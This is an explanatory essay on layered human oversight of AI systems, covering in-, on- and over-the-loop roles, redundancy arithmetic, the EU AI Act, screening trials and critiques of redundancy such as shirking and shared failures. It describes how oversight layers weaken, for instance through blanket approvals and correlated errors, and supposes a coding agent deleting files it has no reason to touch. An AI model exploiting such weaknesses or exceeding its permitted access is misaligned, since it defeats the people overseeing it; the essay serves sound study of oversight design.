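# Layered human oversight of AI systems and the delegation of authority

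## What in, on and over the loop mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Organisations rely on it for software that screens job applicants, reads medical scans or writes computer code, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign and train people and give them both the understanding to notice a problem and the means to act on it. Under this definition, oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe.

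One person seldom handles all the oversight of an AI system. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist may correct the report on a single patient, a system designer may watch for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer may order the system to be retrained. Each is a layer, meaning a person, group or automated check that can stop or correct a decision made below it. Two layers that can catch the same error provide redundancy. Layers also depend on one another through delegation, which is handing the authority to decide or check down to a lower layer, and escalation, which is passing a difficult case or a failure back up.

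Engineers, lawyers and managers describe a person who oversees an AI system as being in, on or over the loop. The loop is the repeating cycle in which the system takes in information, decides, acts and takes in the result.

### A coding agent and three people

Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its own changes until it has finished a task. A developer asks it to fix a bug in the billing software. Before running each command, the agent displays it and waits for the developer to approve it. The developer is in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the system's decision takes effect.

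A team lead is on the loop when she watches a dozen of these agents on a screen and can halt any of them, but they don't wait for her approval before acting. If she sees one deleting files it has no reason to delete, she halts it.

A manager above her has decided that no agent may touch the customer database or the live payment system. He reads a monthly report on what the agents did, what they cost and what went wrong, and he changes the limits if the report worries him. He never sees individual commands. He is over the loop, which means he sets goals, limits and rules and reviews overall results.

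Companies divide the work in much this way. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocommunications authority, makes leaders responsible for setting permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation procedures, while users must follow the rules and report faults promptly. It also describes the approval settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lapses at the end of the session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that type of command. A developer who approves a command permanently has set a rule instead of deciding on each use. For that command, the developer has moved from in the loop to over it, at least until CodeBuddy's monitoring finds a suspicious use and requires new approval.

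Humans do not usually approve every action. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of public specifications for running coding agents, found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive, involved money, affected a live system or reached outside the organisation.

### How usage varies

These definitions are common but not fixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human supplied labels and feedback that a model could learn from. A developer who uses a coding agent may now do all three at once. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this loose usage causes practical problems.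 People apply the phrase both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, although the two affect decisions quite differently.

"Over the loop" is the least settled of the terms. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives it an official definition as one of three kinds of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and no decision goes ahead unless a person actively approves it. With a human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it. The third kind is headed "human-over-the-loop (or human-on-the-loop)", so the framework treats the two phrases as synonyms. Here a person monitors or supervises the system, can take over when the model meets something unexpected, and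 can adjust its parameters while it runs. The PDPC's example is a driver using satellite navigation, who can change the settings during a trip without planning the route again from the start.

That description fits the team lead well but the manager only in part, because he adjusts parameters but cannot take over when an agent misbehaves. The same framework describes Grab, a ride-hailing company that uses AI to allocate more than 5,000 trips a minute. No person reviews individual allocations, but staff continuously review the model's performance. The framework classes this as human-out-of-the-loop. Someone who supervises Grab's model from its overall results does roughly what the manager does with his monthly report, and under the Singapore definitions that person does not oversee the decisions at all. It therefore makes sense to reserve "on the loop" for the person who can step in as things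 happen and "over the loop" for the person who sets limits and reviews results, although some official texts do not use the terms this way.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose dropping the spatial picture and asking what a person's act causes. A human in the loop is "constitutive" because the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is "corrective", meaning that the process produces decisions by default and a person outside it can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

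One way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the person goes to lunch. The developer's agent waits, while the team lead's agents carry on. A small design choice can change which kind of oversight a person has. An older and influential scale of automation places a computer that acts once a human approves at level 5 and one that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6, which makes the difference look like one of degree. Baum and Laux see it as a difference in kind. If the company counts thirty seconds of silence from the developer as consent, the agent no longer has to wait for approval and the developer can only intervene to stop it, even though the developer sits at the same desk and looks at the same screen.

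They then divide corrective roles by timing. Synchronous correction happens while the individual decision can still be stopped, as when the team lead halts an agent. Asynchronous correction comes from periodic review and can only change later decisions. Anticipatory correction sets the bounds of permissible action in advance and revises them with experience. The manager does the last two, so on this account "over the loop" covers two ways of being on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of asynchronous correction. Over three months, eight university tutors read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, after the students had already received the assistant's answers.

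Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for corrective roles in which the person is prepared for the task and able to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. By this definition, a developer who clicks "approve" on everything is not overseeing the system, even though the process needs their approval to continue. A developer who reads each command carefully and so reduces risk can also count as an overseer, since Baum and Laux allow one person both to operate the process and to oversee it. They regard the combination as awkward, however, because someone whose job is to keep the process moving has less critical distance from it, and they recommend placing a more independent overseer at another layer. Even if "oversight" is defined more broadly, a system can require human approval without anybody checking what is approved.

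### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by purpose and timing. It defines control as operational measures taken before or during the system's action to prevent failure. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them. Oversight can help prevent failures only through control. For example, when a team attacks its own coding agent before release to find weaknesses, the exercise prevents no failures until somebody changes the agent or restricts what it can access.

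The manager's decision that agents must stay out of the customer database is policy, so it belongs to oversight. The access rule that blocks an agent's connection to the database is control. The distinction matters because a company may have the policy without the rule, and the policy alone doesn't block the connection.

Both papers acknowledge that the label depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe the line as the system and the inspector as an overseer who removes its bad products, or describe both as a single system with a human in the loop. They consider this a management decision that affects how the organisation documents and runs the arrangement.

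The two distinctions do not coincide, as the running example makes plain:

| Act | Placement | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves a command | In the loop | Constitutive (gate) | Control |
| Team lead watches and can halt the agent | On the loop | Corrective, synchronous | Active oversight, which becomes control when she intervenes |
| Manager sets what the agent may touch | Over the loop | Corrective, anticipatory | Oversight as policy; control once software enforces it |
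| Manager reads monthly reports | Over the loop | Corrective, asynchronous | Oversight after the fact |

Baum and Laux place the important break after the first row. Manheim and Homewood care more about whether an act can still prevent the harm, which separates the monthly report from the rest because it comes too late. Their distinction is the better one for counting a company's defences against the deletion of a database.

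### Parallel checks and chains

Whether more layers make a system safer depends first on how the layers connect, and two formulas describe the main ways they can.

Take a harmful command that would delete billing records. An access rule might block it, the developer might refuse it, and the team lead might halt the agent in time. Any one of the three is enough, so the records are lost only if all three fail. Let each have a miss rate of 30%, meaning that it lets through 30% of harmful commands. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same command is the product of the rates:

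0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate the residual risk of layered checks as the product m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ of the layers' miss rates. In their illustrative example, three automated layers with miss rates of 40%, 30% and 50% let through 6% of users' attempts to override an AI system's instructions. Attempts to retrieve documents that the user has no right to see always pass all three layers, because none can recognise them, and are stopped only by an access rule on the documents themselves. A layer that cannot detect a given kind of error has a miss rate of 100% for it and so does not reduce the risk of that error. The product rule also requires that the layers do not tend to miss the same cases. If the other two layers also missed everything that the 30% layer missed, the joint miss rate would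 be 30%.

Now take a rule in place of a command. The manager decides that agents must not alter anything a customer will see until somebody has tested it. He has to express this clearly, the team lead has to turn it into settings and instructions, and the developer has to apply it when approving commands. Here one failure is enough to defeat the purpose. If each link works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works in

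0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 72.9% of cases.

Small losses at each handover compound. Darapaneni and colleagues write the total loss as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, where ε is the share of the intention lost at each of k handovers. If each handover loses 3%, five lose about 14% of the intention and ten lose about 26%. These figures are again illustrative, not measured, and the formula assumes that no one repairs an earlier mistake at a later handover. People sometimes do. For example, a developer who knows why a rule exists may apply it correctly even if the instruction is badly written.

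The same people in the company form both structures. The developer and the team lead are parallel checks against a harmful command. They are links in a chain when they carry the manager's intentions down, and when they pass news of a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not, up to him. Adding a fourth, equally reliable person to both structures lowers the share of harmful commands that get through from 2.7% to 0.8%, but also lowers the share of rules that arrive intact from 72.9% to 65.6%.

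A check can also be a chain of steps, each of which must succeed. Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying a method's coverage by its detection and remediation rates as a simple measure. The team lead must have the right agent on her screen, recognise that the command is harmful, and halt the agent before the damage is done. If she manages each step 90% of the time, she stops 72.9% of harmful commands and misses 27.1%, so even a fairly diligent person misses close to the 30% assumed above.

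Three positions build on this arithmetic. The first holds that more layers make AI systems safer, since each is another chance to stop an error. The second holds that added layers create new ways to fail, through handovers and people relying on one another. The third holds that people should stop approving most actions individually and concentrate on setting limits and reviewing results. The disagreement is largely about facts: whether reviewers keep checking, whether people catch the errors that machines miss, whether the person in charge has the knowledge and power to decide, and whether anyone who can change the system learns of small failures.

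## The case that more layers of oversight make AI systems safer

The view that more layers make a system safer is older than AI. Martin Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* begins with an emergency landing. His plane had a rudder problem, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau explained that a commercial airliner is a very redundant system, and he argued that public agencies could become reliable in the same way.

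Landau's opponents were administrative reformers who treated duplication as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on American military procurement, quotes his description of their ideal as an organisation whose units fit together exactly and never overlap. Such an organisation works only if every unit works. Landau countered with a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that enough redundancy can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. The probability of failure falls exponentially as designers add redundant parts, so fairly few extra parts can make a system much more reliable.

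Overlap also helps an organisation discover its mistakes, because a unit that works alone may never learn that it is wrong. In Acquisition Talk's example, the US Department of Defense was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch. It learned that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost under $100 million only after SpaceX built a rival rocket. Similarly, when two reviewers of one AI system disagree about an action, the company learns that at least one of them is wrong, even if it doesn't yet know which.

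Landau held a minority view. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), reports that most academics who write about government want to reduce redundancy as far as possible, partly because overlapping programmes are expensive to coordinate. Some legal scholars defend it where much is at stake. In the United States, for example, food stamps and the earned income tax credit both relieve poverty, and if one fails the other may still work. This defence depends on the two programmes having independent risks of failure. Doran traces the overlap to congressional committees protecting their jurisdiction, which makes it accidental. A company's AI review committees could have come to overlap by accident too, so the number of layers does not show that anyone has arranged them to fail independently.

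### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of the layered view is the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which the psychologist James Reason introduced around 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. Harm gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. Reason separated front-line workers' errors from "latent" failures, which are earlier decisions by designers and managers that do no damage until something else goes wrong. For example, a developer might make a front-line error by approving a coding agent's command to delete billing records that a manager had forgotten, perhaps months earlier, to put off limits. The manager's omission is the latent failure.

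*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the model to people working with AI. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models can identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The benchmark's developers concluded that current AI models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this score describes an AI model working alone, whereas a laboratory would use one alongside a researcher who also misses hazards, particularly late at night. On this view, the important measure is how much safer the laboratory becomes when it adds the AI model.

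Suppose the researcher identifies 80% of hazards and the AI identifies 60%. Out of 100 hazards the researcher misses 20. If the AI is as good at finding those 20 as it is at finding the others, it catches 12 of them and 8 get past both:

0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, or 8%.

A model that fails the benchmark thus cuts missed hazards by more than half. Radpour also considers a tired researcher on a night shift who catches only 50% of hazards. Adding an AI that catches 70% lowers the miss rate from 50% to 15%, so the added layer helps most when the researcher misses the most. These figures are projections, and the paper does not measure how such pairs perform in practice.

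The calculation assumes that the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently. Given only their separate miss rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero, if the AI catches everything the researcher overlooks, to 20%, if it overlooks the same hazards. Radpour expects little overlap because people miss things through fatigue, tunnel vision and growing used to small deviations, and a language model has none of these weaknesses. This argument is convincing for lapses of attention, but less so for hazards that neither the researcher's training nor the model's covered. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous situation arises when the researcher defers uncritically to an AI that is wrong, because their errors then coincide. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* points out that adding redundancy cannot reduce the risk below that of a common-cause failure.

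The example also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the researcher ignored half the warnings about hazards they had missed, the AI would help them correct 6 of the 20 misses instead of 12, and the joint miss rate would be 14%. Radpour wants benchmarks to measure researchers' willingness to act on warnings, along with the correlation between human and AI errors.

### What a second approval costs

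Radpour treats false alarms as minor inconveniences and missed hazards as catastrophes. This is reasonable for laboratory explosions, but reviewers of an AI system also make thousands of ordinary decisions, and blocking a good action loses its benefits. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed both kinds of error together in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), with a shorter version of the model in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985).

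In the model, an organisation receives a mixture of good and bad projects. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and reviewers tell each other only their verdicts. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, both of two reviewers must approve, so a project that each would approve with probability p goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, who may still approve it, so the same project goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

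The model applies directly to an AI system's actions. Suppose every reviewer approves 90% of good actions and 30% of bad ones, and that they judge independently:

| Rule | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 99% | 51% |
| Three reviewers, any two must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% |
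| Two pairs, either pair may approve if both its members agree | 96.4% | 17.2% |

Requiring a second approval stops most of the bad actions that the first reviewer lets through, but it also blocks some good ones. The effect is the opposite if a higher layer can overturn a block, though the organisation chart may look identical. When a developer refuses a command, the agent or an impatient colleague can take it to the team lead, who may allow it. Almost every good action then goes ahead, but so do 51% of the bad ones, which is worse than having no team lead at all.

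The two rules differ only in what happens when the reviewers disagree, which here they do over 18% of good actions and 42% of bad ones. Requiring both approvals is better if these disputed actions would do more harm than good on balance:

a · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂),

where a is the share of actions that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good action and x₂ is the loss from a bad one. The same condition determines whether a mandatory second approval is better than a single reviewer.

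Suppose one in a hundred of a coding agent's commands is harmful, so that 10,000 commands include 100 harmful ones and 9,900 good ones. A single developer reviewing them lets through 30 harmful commands and blocks 990 good ones. Adding a second mandatory approval lets through only 9 harmful commands but blocks 1,881 good ones. The second approval therefore blocks about 42 more good commands for each additional harmful one it stops. That is clearly worthwhile for commands that could delete billing records, and clearly not worthwhile for commands that could at worst cause a failed test. This is one reason companies concentrate human approval on destructive and financial actions.

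In the 1984 working-paper version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz judged that, for business investment, the conditions that favour letting either reviewer approve were the more plausible ones. A company that rejects a good product loses the profit, but in a market another company may still take it up. But giving a command to delete live data a second chance of approval helps only if the first reviewer often refuses such commands wrongly.

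The last two rows of the table show that larger groups can reduce both errors at once. Three reviewers who decide by majority approve more good actions and fewer bad ones than any of them would alone. Two pairs approve even fewer bad actions. If each group of four then acts as a single reviewer in the same arrangement one level up, the system approves 99.5% of good actions and 5.8% of bad ones, using up to sixteen reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough of these levels would yield perfect decisions from fallible people, provided that each person does better than chance. Cost prevents this, because additional levels quickly become more expensive while the gains shrink. Their basic model also leaves out the time that extra levels take and the mistakes people make in passing information between them. Still, it gives advocates of layering a better argument than the product of miss rates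 does, because it shows how to stop more bad actions without blocking more good ones.

### Layers in the EU AI Act

European legislators have adopted much of this position. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that remain despite the Act's other requirements for such systems. Human oversight is therefore a further layer of protection behind the technical ones. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, the deployer (the organisation that uses it) may carry out measures that the provider has identified, or both.

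The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Most of these powers belong to someone on the loop. The article also requires the system's design and instructions to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking other evidence.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. At the rates in the table, requiring a second confirmation would reduce the share of false matches that are confirmed from 30% to 9%, and the share of correct matches that are confirmed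 from 90% to 81%. The Act's recital justifies the rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned, which correspond to a large x₂.

The rule may be weaker than it looks. According to the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two people can be the system's operator. Both people also start from the same match, so the same resemblance could mislead them both even if they never speak to each other. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in these areas can do great harm.

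None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product legislation. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act shows that legislators accept the case for layers, but nobody will be able to study whether its layers work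 for some years.

### Breast screening

Researchers have already tested some layered arrangements in medicine on a large scale. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this arrangement with one that included AI as a layer. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final groups as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without.

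The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Their number is a useful measure of what all the layers together missed, though some tumours may have grown since the examination.

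HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not worse, and it did. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, did rise significantly, by 6.7 percentage points from the 73.8% that the medical reference service epocrates gives for standard reading. The miss rate fell from about 26% to about 20%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not bring more false alarms.

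MASAI is good evidence for combining different kinds of layers, but not for adding people, because in most cases the AI replaced the second radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2% while the number of cancers detected rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The arrangement performed well even though the layers were not fully independent. A low score from the AI removed the second human reading, so a cancer that the AI underrated also received less human attention.

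The same review describes a closer test of an added layer. AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, added AI support in a setting where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, with no significant change in the number of women called back for further tests. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, detection did not fall meaningfully when AI replaced one of two radiologists or when the AI was used alone. The result for AI alone weakens the use of breast screening as evidence that people add protection to a capable machine.

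### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court faces a similar problem when a person sued over a debt does not respond. The company that sued asks for a default judgment, and the court has to check the company's documents without hearing the other side. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases, and court attorneys have an average of four minutes to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

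*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, and the court rejected none of them. The law required human review, but this did not guarantee an effective check.

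The researchers then built an assistant that uses a language model to assess each requirement and cite the passages in the case files that support its recommendation. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, a relative gain of 6.0%, and the students who used it were 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most where students would otherwise have to search many pages for a date, an address or a balance, since checking a cited answer is quicker than finding it.

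The assistant reduced both of Sah and Stiglitz's errors in the most serious category. Students with the assistant rejected 82% of cases with major defects, compared with 73% without it, and accepted 91% of valid cases, compared with 82%. The result for defective cases rests on only 11 evaluations, so the difference is one correct rejection. The evidence is somewhat better for inconsistencies in the amount claimed, where students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it.

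Worledge and colleagues also compared the assisted students with the assistant alone. The students did better on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for adding AI to human review than for adding human review to AI. It also lasted only one session, and the participants were newcomers who had a checklist and more than twice the usual time. The researchers warn that weeks or months of use could lead people to rely on the assistant too much or too little, and they plan a year-long study in the court itself.

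## The case that more layers create new ways to fail

Extra safeguards can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that engineers had installed the piece as an additional safety feature.

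After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why such accidents happen. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that adding warnings and safeguards makes a complicated system more complicated, and so may create new categories of accident. In his account, two properties make a system prone to accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can correct it. Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both properties, and that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

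A company's coding agents can have both properties. The team lead's power to halt an agent is a safeguard, but if she halts one halfway through moving billing records between databases, some records may end up in neither. Other agents already reading the new database may then send wrong invoices before she notices.

Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's argument about redundancy compelling but his conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake before it matters. The company could likewise keep a copy of its billing records where no agent can reach it, which would protect the records without giving anyone more to monitor. Perrow's argument therefore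 counts more against piling up checks than against safety measures in general.

### Shared failures, shirking and overcompensation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, and described three ways redundancy can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts from his argument.

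A shared failure occurs when one fault disables all the components that should back each other up. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine failed once in 1,000 flights, a single-engine aircraft would crash about 10 times in 10,000 flights, a two-engine aircraft 8 times, and a three-engine aircraft 12 times. Boeing did a similar analysis for its 777 and chose two engines.

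Yellman (2006), who thinks Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, distinguishes failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common external cause. The distinction is useful for reviewers of AI. If the developer marks a harmful command as safe, the error may spread to the team lead. If the agent's log leaves out what the command will delete, it misleads them both. Hiding the developer's verdict from the team lead would help with the first problem but not the second.

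Shirking happens only among people because a guard, unlike an engine, knows who else is on duty and may watch less carefully in the belief that a colleague will raise the alarm. Psychologists have demonstrated this tendency in experiments on bystanders. The design expert Donald Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed without noticing that some switches were upside down. That is a guess, since reviewers who all trusted the same faulty drawing could have missed the switches no matter how hard they worked.

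Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard exists. Sagan cites research on laws that required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. Child poisonings rose because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, wanted to postpone because of the cold. All four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

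Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised political pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed NASA's rules and engineering culture, which let it treat risky operations as acceptable unless someone could prove them extremely unsafe. Sagan disputes the first explanation, pointing out that engineers and officials knew the cold could affect the seals and analysed the risk that night under NASA's existing safety rules. He objects that Vaughan does not adequately explain why people followed those rules instead of pressing harder to wait until the afternoon, when they expected the weather to improve. But the explanations are compatible, because a manager under pressure to launch has more reason to find a backup reassuring.

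Norman adds that if a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. A developer does much the same by stopping the interruptions with a permanent approval for a type of command, and the company then has one fewer layer than its managers may think.

### How many guards are too many?

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, set out in a reply. A single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards fail independently, then n guards who are each effective with probability e stop an attack with probability

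1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Two guards who are each 60% effective together stop 84% of attacks. If adding a third guard leads to shirking that lowers each guard's effectiveness to 45%, the three together stop 83%, so the site is slightly less secure. Without shirking, three guards would have stopped 98%. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero and the site has no protection.

Bunn showed how much depends on the choice of subtraction. Suppose each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead, so that guards lose 15% of whatever effectiveness they still have. The results are then very different:

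| Number of guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With a multiplier of 0.85, the force is most effective with five guards, and its effectiveness then declines slowly to about 85% with ten. With a multiplier of 0.95, extra guards soon add little, but they do no harm at any realistic number.

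Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces and experienced managers evidently don't believe that a handful of guards is the limit. This is weak evidence, since managers whose sites are never attacked have little chance to discover they are wrong. He also points out that added guards can make each other more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to critical tasks, so that no single traitor can cause a disaster. But he also lists drawbacks of expansion that Sagan left out, such as tired guards working longer hours and hurried background checks on new recruits.

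We can calculate how much shirking would make a second guard harmful without knowing the true curve. If one guard alone has effectiveness e, a second guard improves security as long as both remain above 1 − √(1 − e). For guards who start at 75%, the threshold is 50%, so each would have to lose more than a third of their effectiveness before adding the second reduced security. The developer and the team lead, who each catch 70% of harmful commands when working alone, would each have to fall below about 45%. Smaller losses still waste effort, and they mean that multiplying the original miss rates underestimates the chance that both guards miss.

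Bunn thinks only data can settle which curve is right. He suggests using the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage, in which both sides carry harmless weapons like those used in laser tag. People from outside the guard force should design the tests, because guards are unlikely to take their own shirking seriously. But guards know when an exercise is taking place, which could hide the behaviour it should measure.

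Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two. The conference version starts with administrators who have eight guards and need ten. They hire whenever they perceive a gap in security, and their perception lags several months behind events.

Shared failure was the only mechanism that by itself made adding guards reduce security. As the guard force outgrew the managers' capacity to supervise it, attackers could infiltrate it more easily. Security rose at first and then fell, and administrators responded to the fall by hiring more guards. Overcompensation led administrators to run more risky facilities when they felt safe. This did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system in a state where infiltration easily could.

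In Ghaffarzadegan's model, shirking causes waste on its own and makes infiltration more damaging when the two are combined. On his assumptions, a force of 12 guards is weaker than a force of 10, and it takes about 18 to match the original 10. Hiring more guards eventually makes up the loss only because he assumes that no guard's effectiveness ever falls below 55%, whereas in Sagan's model it falls to zero. The two disagree about shirking because they chose different curves for effectiveness, and neither measured one. Ghaffarzadegan's practical advice, that managers who add guards should also add the capacity to supervise them, is more robust.

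### From guards to reviewers

These models describe guards, and they apply to reviewers of an AI system only if the reviewers know about each other, can each catch errors that another misses, and can reduce their effort without anyone noticing. If the company records who approved each command and samples the approvals for mistakes, a developer has less reason to leave the checking to the team lead. An automated layer, such as an access rule, blocks the same commands however many people review commands after it, although those people may check less carefully because the rule exists.

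A treacherous guard is also worse than a careless reviewer, because the guard fights the other guards. A careless reviewer doesn't change the others' chances of catching an error unless they rely on that reviewer's approval. But a reviewer's shirking may be harder to spot. The guard models count only attacks that get through, whereas reviewers can also block good actions. A developer who stops reading commands and approves them all will no longer block any good ones, so colleagues may think the review process has improved.

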